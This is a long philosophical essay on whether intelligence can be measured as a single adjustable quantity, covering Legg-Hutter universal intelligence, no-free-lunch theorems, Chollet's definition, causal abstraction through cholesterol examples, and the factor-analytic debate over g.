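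Even C's clear victory depends on a short list of tests. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that, across all environments a computer could simulate, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one. Wherever two agents first act differently, some possible environment rewards one agent's choice forever and gives the other nothing. People have good reason to ignore such contrived environments, but they have to give that reason.

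### Counting every environment

Legg and Hutter tried to avoid picking a list of tasks by including all the environments that a computer could simulate. Their formula for the intelligence of an agent *π* is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*),

where the sum runs over every such environment *μ*.

An environment sends the agent observations and rewards, and the agent sends back actions. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins the coins if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that agent *π* can expect in environment *μ*. The formula includes only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so that no single environment can outweigh the rest by giving enormous rewards.

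*K*(*μ*) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, and every extra bit halves the environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. Some inequality in the weights is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many environments and equal positive weights would add up to infinity.

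Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because they think an intelligent agent prefers simple explanations. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. A complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but that answer would count as wrong on an intelligence test. Under their formula, Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which is a fairly complex environment. A crude program that remembers which actions have led to rewards would score higher.

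The preference for simplicity is a human choice. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments but rejects giving simpler environments more weight. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), this weighting makes an agent's score depend almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

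*K* involves another choice, because the length of a program depends on its language. In this theory, choosing a language means choosing a "reference machine" to run the program. A program can run on a different machine if a translator is attached, so switching machines adds at most the translator's length. Even a 20-bit translator, though, can change an environment's weight by a factor of a million. Legg and Hutter call their measure objective but admit that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple.

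Eight years later Hutter and Jan Leike showed how large the effect can be. For any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it very nearly the highest possible score. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had designed, gets the top score by definition when it and the test use the same machine, but its score can be almost zero when the test uses a different one. This happens, for example, when the test's machine gives nearly all the weight to an environment where AIXI's first move leads to no reward forever and any other first move leads to full reward forever. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

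These machines are rigged, and the paper calls them unnatural. The result doesn't show that switching between ordinary programming languages would change whether a person scores as more intelligent than a thermostat. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One could require a short translator to some standard machine, but then someone would have to choose the standard machine.

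### No free lunch

According to the "no free lunch" theorems of the 1990s, all learning methods do equally well on average over all possible problems. This seems to rule out general intelligence, since "more intelligent" would then only mean "better suited to a particular set of problems".

Four closed boxes each hold a red or a green ball. Someone opens two and finds red both times. The other two could hold red and red, red and green, green and red, or green and green. The third ball is red in half of these cases, so guessing "red again" does no better on average than guessing "green". *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general result that, with *k* possible answers, the patterns that fit the past divide equally among the *k* answers to any new question.

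The argument assumes that every pattern counts equally, and nearly all possible patterns are noise. At most one in 512 strings of 0s and 1s can be shortened by ten bits or more. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, show that real data are very different. They took neural networks designed to recognise images and trained them on tables of data, such as airline delay records, rearranged as images. The networks still found patterns that held for new cases. A preference for simple patterns can therefore help in very different fields.

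The theorems also fail under much weaker assumptions. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* shows that if we choose the probability of each search problem at random, the conditions for a no-free-lunch result hold with probability zero.

It still follows from the theorems that every learner has to start with some bias. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that experience can't supply the first one, because even a learner that has seen many problems needs an assumption about what the next will be like. They add that "simplicity" can stand for almost any preference, since any pattern has a short description in a suitable language.

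A bias of this kind, though, is an assumption about what the world is like, not a value. Task weights often combine such assumptions with values. A lifeguard rarely has to pull anyone out of the water, but nothing else she does matters as much. We could use drowning statistics to establish how often the task comes up, but not to decide how much it should count. So the regularity of the world explains how one learner can be better than another at most things people care about, but it doesn't determine which things those are.

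### Learning efficiently, and passing for someone else

Chollet makes the choice openly. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* he defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Leaving out some technical detail, each task contributes

value × skill × difficulty of generalizing ÷ (prior knowledge + experience),

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks. "Difficulty of generalizing" means how far the final test departs from what the system could master in training. If two systems reach the same skill on the same hard task, but one needed twice as much information, counting what it knew at the start, that one earns half as much credit.

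Chollet separates intelligence from skill. A program that stored the right move for every situation in a video game could play perfectly, but it would score poorly on intelligence because it needed so much data. He says that the value of each task is subjective, and that a test of human-like intelligence should give no value to tasks irrelevant to human life. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. Fit people tend to do well at running, swimming and basketball, but their fitness would not help them on the surface of Venus.

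Chollet also had to decide which resources count. His formula lowers a learner's score for the information it has to be given, and he mentions computation, time, energy and risk as alternatives. Legg and Hutter had objected to definitions that include limited resources, since a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain was smaller. The objection has less force against Chollet because his formula ignores brain size. Still, the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) seems right to treat efficient learning as one sign of intelligence and to doubt that it is all people mean by the word.

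A more radical proposal uses no task weights. *What is Intelligence?* (Mitropolsky, 2026), on the website of the Poggio Lab at MIT, starts from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human. In Mitropolsky's version, system B talks to a partner that is either another copy of B or system A pretending to be B. If B can hardly do better than chance at telling which, A counts as at least as intelligent as B. If, in addition, B can't pass as A, then A counts as more intelligent.

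This test would probably rank C first among the three systems in the table, assuming the conversation covers the three subjects and C can hide its strengths. A is too poor at navigation to pass as B, and B is too poor at mathematics to pass as A. Mitropolsky describes systems that can't imitate one another as equally intelligent. But suppose a system D scores 92, 45 and 45. D and B can't imitate each other either, so A and D would both equal B, even though D is above A. It would be more natural to say that some pairs have no ranking.

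The method also depends on choices, such as how long the conversation lasts and how far above chance B's guesses may be. He has proved that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C, but only for a special class of systems and a modified version of the test. The test also rewards skill at acting, so a very intelligent system that was bad at pretending to be stupid would rank lower than it should.

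### One scale or many

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject what they call the linear model of intelligence, which places every mind on a single scale. People who speak of AI passing "human level" on its way to superintelligence are usually thinking of this model. Like Legg and Hutter, Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence by the ability to achieve goals in environments, but they argue that there is no correct way to weight the many possible goals and environments. One model might give a system a score of 3.56, while another, about as plausible, would give a very different result.

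Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be "strange intelligence", far better than people at some things and worse at others, with odd mistakes even where it is strong. A vision system might mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, which no person would do. On the linear model, this mistake makes the system seem far below us. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence. The same reasoning supports Bostrom's point that we could infer little from a machine's IQ about what else it could do.

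This argument is convincing for systems like A and B, whose strengths differ, but less so for systems like C. It would matter little if most abilities rose and fell together, since most reasonable weightings would then agree. The two philosophers accept that a measurable common basis for many abilities would partly answer their objections, but they doubt that one exists, partly because of the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that people have various specific abilities and no all-purpose one. Gardner's view is a claim about how minds work, and the difficulty of choosing weights does not establish it.

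Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis had a similar dispute in December 2025. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* also reports the reply from Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who called LeCun "just plain incorrect" and said he was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence".

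Hassabis granted that, under the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some extent. But he called brains "extremely general", and said that in principle a general system can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

Much of this disagreement is about the word "general". People are narrow compared with everything a mind could conceivably do, which is LeCun's standard, and remarkably broad compared with the tasks they evolved for, which is Hassabis's. Both can be right, as Chollet's comparison with fitness suggests. Hassabis also appeals to what a system could learn in principle, but this doesn't help measure intelligence. With unlimited time and memory, an old home computer could run any learning program that a modern data centre can. Generality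 in this sense hardly comes in degrees, so it can't be what people mean when they say one mind is more intelligent than another.

LeCun does not deny that intelligence exists. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports that in 2026 he suggested intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training. That is close to Chollet's view, and it means a narrow mind could have a lot of intelligence.

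### Would a neutral definition name something adjustable?

An agent's score on Legg and Hutter's formula would still be a summary index if everyone agreed on a reference machine and the score no longer depended on anyone's preferences. An agent could raise its score by 1/1,024 by going from complete failure to complete success in a single environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long, or by improving very slightly in every environment. Someone who saw only the score couldn't tell which had happened, and so wouldn't know what else the agent could now do.

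The same goes for C in the table. We can rank it above A without a value judgement, but its designers may have achieved that lead with one change to the whole system or with separate work on mathematics, navigation and conversation. Chollet's definition comes closer to naming a mechanism, since one way of learning might serve many subjects. But his formula also takes an average, and a system could learn languages quickly but take a long time to learn its way around a town.

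Something can be adjustable even if describing it involves a value judgement. Doctors decide which blood pressures to call healthy, partly by weighing the risk of a stroke against the side effects of treatment, and they have changed the threshold more than once. But blood pressure is a physical quantity, and a drug that lowers it works the same way whatever threshold they choose.

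## When a summary quantity can be changed as a unit

Drugs can lower both blood pressure and total cholesterol. But total cholesterol is a sum of different substances, and philosophers of causation often use it as an example of a number that people can change in several ways with different results. An index of intelligence could have the same problem.

### What counts as a cause

On Woodward's interventionist account, *X* causes *Y* if some intervention on *X* would change *Y*. The intervention must affect *Y* only through *X*, unlike the placebo and the noisy heater, and must leave *Y*'s other causes unchanged.

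This definition requires only that some intervention make a difference. People who want to use a cause usually also need to predict what will happen if they set *X* to a particular value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a prediction is true only if every intervention that sets *X* to that value in the circumstances under discussion would have the predicted result.

Suppose a safe opens only when its dial is at 15, where it is now. The claim "If the dial were somewhere between 10 and 30, the safe would open" fits the present situation, but it is false on this account because someone could turn the dial to 20. The range is too coarse to predict whether the safe will open. "Ten points more intelligent" may likewise be too coarse to predict what a system will do.

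### Two kinds of cholesterol

Researchers usually assume that once they have set a variable to some value, it doesn't matter how they did it. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), the philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines point out that this often fails for variables that people define from other variables. They imagine that total cholesterol consists of two kinds: LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. (The medical facts are less tidy. Drugs that raise HDL have mostly failed to prevent heart disease.)

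With some invented numbers, let

risk = 2 × LDL − HDL, and total = LDL + HDL.

A patient with an LDL of 100 and an HDL of 50 has a total cholesterol of 150 and a risk of 150. If LDL rises by 10, the total rises to 160 and the risk to 170. If HDL rises by 10 instead, the total also rises to 160, but the risk falls to 140. Raising total cholesterol by 10 therefore has no single effect on risk. Depending on how the rise is divided between LDL and HDL, the risk can change by anything from −10 to +20, and it stays the same if a third of the rise is LDL.

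Spirtes and Scheines call this an ambiguous manipulation. Holding one part fixed does not remove the ambiguity because, as Dong points out in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, changing the total then just means changing the other part.

Now suppose that the rule is

risk = LDL + HDL.

Raising the total by 10 now adds 10 to the risk, whichever substance goes up. The total is still a sum of two different substances, but someone who cares only about heart disease no longer needs to know which one increased.

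Researchers can easily miss the problem in an experiment. In Spirtes and Scheines's example, HDL and LDL cholesterol are each either high or low, and a "medium" total means that one is high and the other low. About 48% of the population have heart disease. Setting everyone's total to medium would lower this to 10% if HDL were high, but raise it to 80% if LDL were high. Researchers who ran a careful randomised trial of one diet might find the 10% and report it as the effect of medium cholesterol, because their data would not show that another diet could have the opposite effect.

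*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) says this is why early diet studies disagreed about whether higher total cholesterol raised or lowered the risk of heart disease. The researchers needed two variables but were using one. *The Problem of Variable Choice* (Woodward, 2015) argues that some choices of variables are better than others for finding causes.

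### The general condition

Rubenstein and colleagues ask when a simple causal model can stand in for a detailed one. They require that making a change in the detailed model, working out the consequences and then summarising them gives the same result as making the corresponding change in the simple model. For example, to predict the pressure in a heated container of gas, one could in principle follow every molecule and then compute the pressure, or one could just use the temperature, and the answers would match. A model that contains only total cholesterol fails this requirement because it gives one answer where the detailed model gives two.

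The condition for a summary to work is that two detailed states may share a summary value only if they have the same effects. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call this the abstract invariance condition. To put a simple version in symbols, let *x* and *x′* be two detailed states, such as two pairs of LDL and HDL levels, and let *T* be the rule that computes the summary. Then *T* has a definite effect on an outcome *Y* if

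P(*Y* | *do*(*x*)) = P(*Y* | *do*(*x′*)) whenever *T*(*x*) = *T*(*x′*).

The first cholesterol example fails the condition because an LDL of 110 with an HDL of 50 and an LDL of 100 with an HDL of 60 give the same total but different risks, 170 and 140.

Rubenstein and colleagues prove that an average can be changed as a unit if every part of it has the same total effect, even when the parts affect different things. Suppose that an extra hour of mathematics adds six marks to a pupil's mathematics exam and nothing elsewhere, while an extra hour of reading adds two marks each in English, history and science. Either hour adds six marks in total. The number of extra hours therefore has a definite effect on the pupil's total marks, but its effect on the mathematics mark depends on how the hours are divided between the two lessons.

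Exact equality of this kind is rare. In *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding*, Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2023) describe unequal effects as normal, which means that the effect of changing a sum is usually undefined until someone specifies how to change it. Economists often face this problem. In *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, Casini, Moneta and Capasso mention gross domestic product and total imports, whose parts may have very different effects, and statistical agencies often publish only the totals.

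Whether a summary passes also depends on which changes people can make. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) describes 99 voters in three groups, where the members of each group respond alike to two advertisements. If a campaign can only run the advertisements, a model with three group totals is enough. But if a campaign worker could also persuade a single voter in private, no change in the simple model would clearly correspond to that. Beckers and Halpern therefore propose stricter definitions, which require a summary to account for more of the changes possible in the detailed model.

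This matters for intelligence because a test score might behave like a single quantity under all the influences people ordinarily meet, such as schooling and illness, but not under a newly invented kind of influence. A machine that could rewrite its own program would have many new kinds available.

### Degrees of ambiguity

Suppose the risk is 1.1 × LDL + 0.9 × HDL. Raising the total by 10 then raises the risk by 11 if the increase is all LDL and by 9 if it is all HDL. The condition strictly fails, but a prediction of "about 10" is close enough for most purposes. No sharp line separates this case from the one where the results were 20 and −10. Dong argues that researchers should weigh a broad variable's ambiguity against its advantages, since broad variables are often easier to measure and reveal patterns that are hard to see in detailed ones.

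Dong's own example of an in-between case is biodiversity. More diverse ecosystems tend to be more stable, but two habitats with the same diversity can differ in how their species interact, and so in how stable they are. Someone who adds species without considering these interactions may not get the stability they expected. But among habitats where species interact in similar ways, diversity can reasonably count as a cause of stability.

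Changing the same summary can also have a definite effect on one outcome and an ambiguous effect on another. In a second version of their example, Spirtes and Scheines suppose that a medium total gives a 30% chance of heart disease whichever kind of cholesterol is high. But HDL also causes a different disease, with a 90% chance if HDL is high and a 20% chance if it is low. Setting the total to medium therefore has a definite effect on heart disease but an ambiguous one on the other disease, so we have to say which disease we mean when we ask whether total cholesterol is a cause.

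When a summary is ambiguous, one remedy is to average over the ways of changing it. Xia and Bareinboim illustrate this with two cheap insurance plans. Customers with one plan have 90% of their claims approved, and customers with the other have 10%. If one company sells four of the 90% plans for every 10% plan, and its rival does the reverse, the average chance of approval on a cheap plan is 74% at the first company and 26% at the rival. So "buy a cheap plan" has a definite average effect once we know the company.

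The average is useful for prediction only as long as the mixture of causes behind it stays the same. If people's test scores have risen mainly through schooling, we can use the record of those gains to predict what more schooling of that kind will do, but it would be risky to use it to predict the effects of a drug that raised scores by the same amount.

### When the method has side effects

If two ways of changing a quantity have different effects, that doesn't prove the quantity is only an index. Suppose exercise and surgery both reduce people's weight by 10 kilograms, but the people who exercised live longer. Exercise may have strengthened their hearts directly, in which case we learn little from the difference about what losing weight does. Judea Pearl makes a related point in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, where he treats manipulations as convenient ways to learn about causal relations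 that exist independently of them.

Dong agrees that inconsistent results can come from imperfect interventions, and distinguishes these cases from ones where the quantity itself has no definite effect. Researchers can try to allow for a side effect, for example by looking at how much longer people live when they exercise without losing weight. A correction like this wouldn't work for total cholesterol, because adding LDL is one way of raising the total, not a side effect of raising it.

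The same pill relieves one person's headache and not another's, so anyone comparing two ways of raising a quantity should try them on similar people.

### Temperature, horsepower, strength and fitness

Temperature comes close to meeting the condition, but it can be treated as a unit only after the heat has had time to spread. A frozen pie that has spent two minutes in a microwave may be scalding at the edge and icy in the middle, so its average temperature is a poor guide to how hot a given part is.

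One horsepower is the power needed to lift 550 pounds by one foot every second. An engine's power is its turning force multiplied by its speed, so an engineer can raise it by making the engine push harder or turn faster. With suitable gears, either change lets the engine lift the same load at the same rate, because gears exchange speed for force. Without gears, a fast engine with little turning force might not lift the load at all. Doubling a car's power raises its top speed by roughly a quarter if its weight and shape stay the same and the gears suit the engine. How the power was raised matters more for fuel consumption and noise than for top speed.

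Muscular strength, the bundle of correlations that Alexander compares with intelligence, is less like temperature. Someone can raise the average strength of their arms and legs by exercising either. Their choice matters a lot for pull-ups but less for moving a piano, which takes both.

Biological fitness is harder to classify as a cause or a summary. On one common definition, an organism's fitness is the number of offspring it can expect to have. An insect might gain fitness by resisting a poison or by laying more eggs. Suppose a variety with 10% more expected offspring than its rival starts as half of the population. If the offspring resemble their parents, it should make up about 52.4% of the next generation, whichever advantage it has. Some philosophers of biology take regularities like this as evidence that fitness is a cause of evolutionary change. Others regard fitness as a statistical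 summary. In their view, the resistance and the eggs cause the change, and the 52.4% follows by arithmetic, since expected offspring are the expected members of the next generation.

For other outcomes, the source of the fitness matters. If a farmer sprays twice as much poison, the resistant insects may survive while the ones that lay more eggs die out.

The dispute about fitness also shows that any index can pass the test trivially, since raising it by 10 has a definite effect on its own value. An effect is informative only if the outcome is something other than the index or its definition.

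### An index of reasoning and vocabulary

In *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, Spirtes asks whether psychological traits such as extraversion are really mixtures of different traits. The same question arises for any score that combines several mental tests.

Suppose an index averages a reasoning score and a vocabulary score. Success at an unfamiliar kind of puzzle depends mostly on reasoning (0.8 × reasoning + 0.1 × vocabulary). Understanding a newspaper article depends more on vocabulary (0.3 × reasoning + 0.6 × vocabulary), and solving a crossword depends equally on both (0.5 × reasoning + 0.5 × vocabulary). These weights are invented. The table shows the effects of three ways of raising the index by 10 points.

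| Change in the two scores | Unfamiliar puzzle | Newspaper article | Crossword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning +20 | +16 | +6 | +10 |
| Vocabulary +20 | +2 | +12 | +10 |
| Both +10 | +9 | +9 | +10 |

If we know only that the index rose by 10 points, we can predict the crossword gain exactly, but the puzzle gain could be anywhere from 2 to 16. The index is therefore an adjustable parameter for crosswords but an ambiguous one for puzzles. It could still predict puzzle scores very well in a population where reasoning and vocabulary always rose together, as in the last row, but the predictions would fail if somebody taught vocabulary alone.

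This would change if the two abilities affected each other strongly enough. Suppose gains spread between them the way heat spreads through a gas, so that 20 extra points in either soon became 10 in each. Every way of raising the index would then produce the results in the last row, including a gain of 9 on the puzzle. The index would be an adjustable parameter for all three outcomes, even though it began as only an average.

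If both abilities instead drew on a shared resource in the brain, of the kind Hanson mentioned, that resource would be the thing to adjust, and the index would only measure it. Vocabulary lessons could raise the index without increasing the resource.

Without changing anybody's abilities, researchers can look for a clue to whether the index can be changed as a unit by comparing people with the same index score. In the version of the cholesterol example where the total determines the risk of heart disease, a patient's LDL level adds no information about that risk once the total is known. With the weights above, however, a person with 110 for reasoning and 90 for vocabulary scores 97 on the puzzle, while a person with those two scores reversed gets only 83. Both have an index of 100, so the separate scores help predict the puzzle score even when the index is known.

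Finding no such difference would be encouraging, but it wouldn't reveal what a new way of raising the index would do.

### Three questions for the evidence

An experiment can measure how far a general ability behaves like temperature by asking three things:

1. Does one change move many abilities?
2. Do different ways of making the change agree in their effects?
3. Does the result hold outside the tasks used to measure it?

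To find out how many abilities a change affects, researchers have to test some that it did not directly target. Vocabulary lessons that improve only vocabulary are a poor candidate for raising general intelligence. But improvement in many abilities is not enough to show that they changed as a unit, since a school can raise marks in ten subjects through ten separate courses.

Comparing different methods takes more work because researchers need at least two that raise the index by the same amount in similar people, and then have to compare the gains on everything else. Gains of 16 and 2 on the puzzle would be strong evidence against a single quantity, while gains of 9 and 10 would be good evidence for one, at least for puzzles. Small studies may be unable to tell these results apart, and a side effect of one method may cause an apparent disagreement.

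The last question helps rule out changes that improve only the measurement. People who practise the kinds of items on a test usually score higher on it, whether or not they have improved at anything else. To find out whether training transfers to other tasks, experimenters have to give people problems that neither the training nor the index included. The puzzle in the table has to be unfamiliar because once a course teaches it, a higher score may show only that students were taught the puzzle.

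## What correlations between test scores show

Most of what psychologists know about human intelligence comes from giving many people the same set of tests, without trying to change anyone's abilities. The most reliable finding is that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the others. There are at least three serious explanations for this, and they imply different results if someone did change one of those abilities.

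### Spearman's schoolboys

The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported the pattern in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). At a preparatory school, he compared boys' ranks in classics, French, English and mathematics with their musical talent and their ability to tell apart two notes of nearly the same pitch. All fifteen correlations were positive, ranging from 0.83 between classics and French to 0.40 between musical talent and pitch discrimination. Musical talent correlated more strongly with classics, at 0.63, than with pitch discrimination.

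Spearman concluded that different intellectual activities correlate because they all draw on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". Psychologists came to call this *g*, and they extract it using factor analysis. In the simplest form of factor analysis, each test score is *g* multiplied by a number called the test's loading, plus a part specific to that test. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Three tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 would therefore correlate with each other at 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48.

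A statistician knows only the correlations and has to work back to the loadings. Here 0.72 × 0.54 ÷ 0.48 = 0.81, which is the square of the first loading, so that loading must be 0.9. With three tests, some set of loadings nearly always reproduces the correlations. But twenty loadings have to reproduce 190 correlations when there are twenty tests, so the model can easily fail to fit.

A single factor failed to explain the correlations when psychologists collected larger and more varied sets of scores. Similar tests, such as two tests of vocabulary, correlate more strongly than a single factor allows. Psychologists responded by adding narrower factors, such as verbal or spatial ability, and keeping *g* as the broadest. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer objects in Cato Unbound's *The Fundamental Intuition* that once there are several factors, *g* is like a line of longitude, a convenient way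 to describe where people are on the map. Other lines would serve equally well, and nobody should expect to find the line on the ground.

The square of a test's loading is the share of its variance, or spread of scores between people, that *g* accounts for. The average share is about 60% for the three invented tests, and usually lower for real ones. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), puts the typical share at around a third. The pseudonymous blogger Dalliard, who defends *g* against Shalizi in *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, says it is generally less than half. Dalliard also gives 59% for one set of tests, but that figure excludes variance from measurement error and from whatever is specific to a single test.

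If *g* accounts for a third of the variance, people who are 15 points above the mean on *g* will average about 9 points above the mean on a typical test. That is useful, but many people with the same *g* will do much better or worse than that.

### Athletes and mice

Physical abilities also have a general factor. In *Factors of mental and physical abilities*, the blogger dynomight (2021) examined three studies in which students took several physical fitness tests. In a study of college students in Michigan, most of the correlations were positive and none were negative. Even grip strength was positively correlated with speed in a 75-yard dash. The correlations among mental tests were somewhat stronger, but the people who took them were also more varied, which can strengthen correlations. For example, adding 80-year-olds to a group of 20-year-olds would raise the correlations among almost any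 physical tests, because the older people would do worse on all of them.

Few people would conclude from a correlation between grip strength and sprint speed that one quantity in the body produces both. The causes are probably mixed, as in Alexander's example of strength.

There is also some evidence of a general factor in other animals. Louis Matzel and colleagues (2003), in *Individual Differences in the Expression of a "General" Learning Ability in Mice*, gave 56 mice five learning tasks, including finding their way through a maze and choosing between odours. One factor accounted for 38% of the variance. Explanations of the human pattern based on schooling or exam anxiety can't apply to mice.

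The evidence from animals as a whole is weaker. *How General Is Cognitive Ability in Non-Human Animals?* (Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues, 2020) combines 555 correlations from many studies and reports an average of about 0.19. The average may be low partly because animal tests are often short and unreliable, which lowers correlations. But it would be hard to argue from 0.19 that most animal abilities depend mainly on one thing.

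### One cause behind every test

The most natural explanation of *g* is that some property of the brain affects performance on every test. Psychologists have suggested nerve signal speed, brain size and working memory capacity, among others. The psychologist Arthur Jensen, whom Dalliard quotes, compared the brain to two electric motors that do different jobs but run off the same battery. As the battery runs down, both motors slow at the same rate, although they have no parts in common.

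If this explanation is right, recharging the battery would speed up both motors, while oiling one motor would not affect the other. Raising the common cause should therefore raise every test score in proportion to its loading, and coaching people in tricks specific to one test should not change their other scores.

Several of the suggested properties correlate with test scores, but none is generally accepted as the single cause of *g*, as van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues noted in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006).

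People who reject *g* often argue that many independent causes, such as different genes, could produce the correlations. A commenter on dynomight's article replied that *g* could still be a single quantity. Temperature is one quantity although sunlight, friction and chemical reactions can all raise it, and many genes could influence *g* in the same way. To test this, researchers could check whether the genes all change people's various abilities in the same proportions.

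### A thousand independent abilities

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear without a common cause. In his explanation, known as sampling, each test uses many small abilities, and two tests correlate because they use some of the same ones. Hanson's argument that shared modules would produce *g* is a version of this explanation.

Suppose a mind has 1,000 abilities. Each varies between people by the same amount, with a variance of 1, and none is related to any other. A test adds up a person's levels on 500 abilities picked at random, and a second test does the same with its own random 500. Half of the abilities in the first test will, on average, also be in the second, so the tests share about 250. Each test then has a variance of 500, of which 250 comes from shared abilities, and the correlation is

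250 ÷ 500 = 0.5.

The overlap will almost always be between 230 and 270, so any two such tests will correlate at close to 0.5. This result depends on the tests being broad. If each used only 100 of the 1,000 abilities, two tests would share about 10 and correlate at about 0.1.

Factor analysis would give each of the broad tests a loading of about 0.71, since multiplying two tests' loadings gives their correlation, which is about 0.5. Each test also correlates at 0.71 with the total of all 1,000 abilities. Once we know a person's total, their score on one test doesn't help us predict their score on another. So the total is a perfectly good *g* in this example.

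Raising it would be as laborious as improving Hanson's modules, because a change to one ability leaves the other 999 as they were.

Shalizi simulated a less tidy version. He invented 2,766 independent abilities and eleven tests, the same number as in a widely used adult intelligence test. Each test used between 154 and 479 abilities from a shared pool of 500, plus others of its own. He then gave the tests to 1,000 simulated people. One factor accounted for 48% of the variance, and a standard statistical check did not reject the hypothesis that a single factor explained all the correlations. When he repeated this a thousand times with new tests, one factor accounted for an average of 29% of the variance.

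His purpose was to show that using factor analysis to find causes is like telling the time with a stopped clock, which may happen to be right but gives no evidence of the time. He doesn't offer the simulation as a realistic account of thinking. Real intelligence tests fail the check that his simulated ones passed, so if anything his imaginary abilities produce too neat a *g*.

### Shalizi and Dalliard

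Shalizi also argues that the correlations are positive partly because of how psychologists design the tests. They accept a new intelligence test if it correlates with the old ones, so all the accepted tests can be expected to correlate. For any set of positively correlated scores, the leading factor is mathematically certain to have a positive loading on every test.

Dalliard accepts the mathematics but has a strong reply about the tests. Several psychologists tried to measure separate abilities but got correlated ones anyway. The 1989 edition of the Woodcock-Johnson tests was meant to measure nine broad abilities, and its designers were not interested in *g*. All the correlations among its 29 parts were still positive, though the lowest was only 0.046. Jean Piaget designed his tasks to study how children's thinking develops, not to rank them. When researchers gave 27 of these tasks to 150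 children, they found a general factor too, which agreed closely with the children's scores on an ordinary intelligence test.

Dalliard also points to a study of 42 tests from three separate sets, in which all 861 correlations were positive and each set gave practically the same *g*. He thinks this counts against sampling, because if sampling were right, different tests should sample different abilities and so produce different general factors. But in the example with 1,000 abilities, every large set of tests would also give the same *g*, since each set's *g* would estimate the same total. The finding rules out only versions of sampling in which the sets draw on largely different abilities.

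Dalliard's most interesting argument is that the sampling theory would not disprove *g* even if it were true. A person's height is the sum of the lengths of many bones, yet it is real, varies between people, and has consequences. The total weight of a pile of rocks is likewise real even if no rock influences another, and a truck's springs will sag by the same amount whichever rocks contribute most to that weight.

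This is right, so Shalizi's title claims too much. A total of independent abilities would not be a myth and could predict a great deal. In one large British study that Dalliard cites, *g* at age 11 accounted for 59% of the differences in mathematics results about five years later and 18% of those in art and design.

But Dalliard goes on to call the choice between sampling and a single cause, in many ways, "a distinction without a difference". That is fair for a college choosing between applicants, but the difference matters a great deal to a teacher who wants to improve students' abilities. If the sampling account is right, improving one ability can raise the overall score without improving the others, just as adding a stone to a pile makes the pile heavier but not the other stones.

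Shalizi is therefore right that finding a general factor does not show what causes it, and Dalliard is right that the correlations are a fact about people that any theory has to explain. Dalliard also cites genetic and training studies, which are a different kind of evidence because they concern what changes people's abilities.

### Sampling with bottlenecks

Thomson's version of sampling has trouble explaining some findings. Jensen pointed out that repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly, although they seem to need many of the same abilities. Vocabulary correlates more strongly with arranging patterned blocks, although the two tasks look completely different. Brain damage also sometimes destroys one ability and spares others that usually correlate with it, which would be surprising if they relied on the same parts.

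In 2016 Kovacs and Conway proposed a refinement called process overlap theory, which divides mental processes into specific ones, such as those for handling words or shapes, and general ones, mostly for controlling attention. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*, which favours the theory, says the main difference from Thomson is that tests use the general processes more often than the specific ones. But as *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* explains, no single process is necessary for every question on every test, so there is still no one general ability.

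The general processes act as bottlenecks. According to *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, a person can make up for a weak specific process with another of the same kind, but cannot make up for a weak general process with a strong one.

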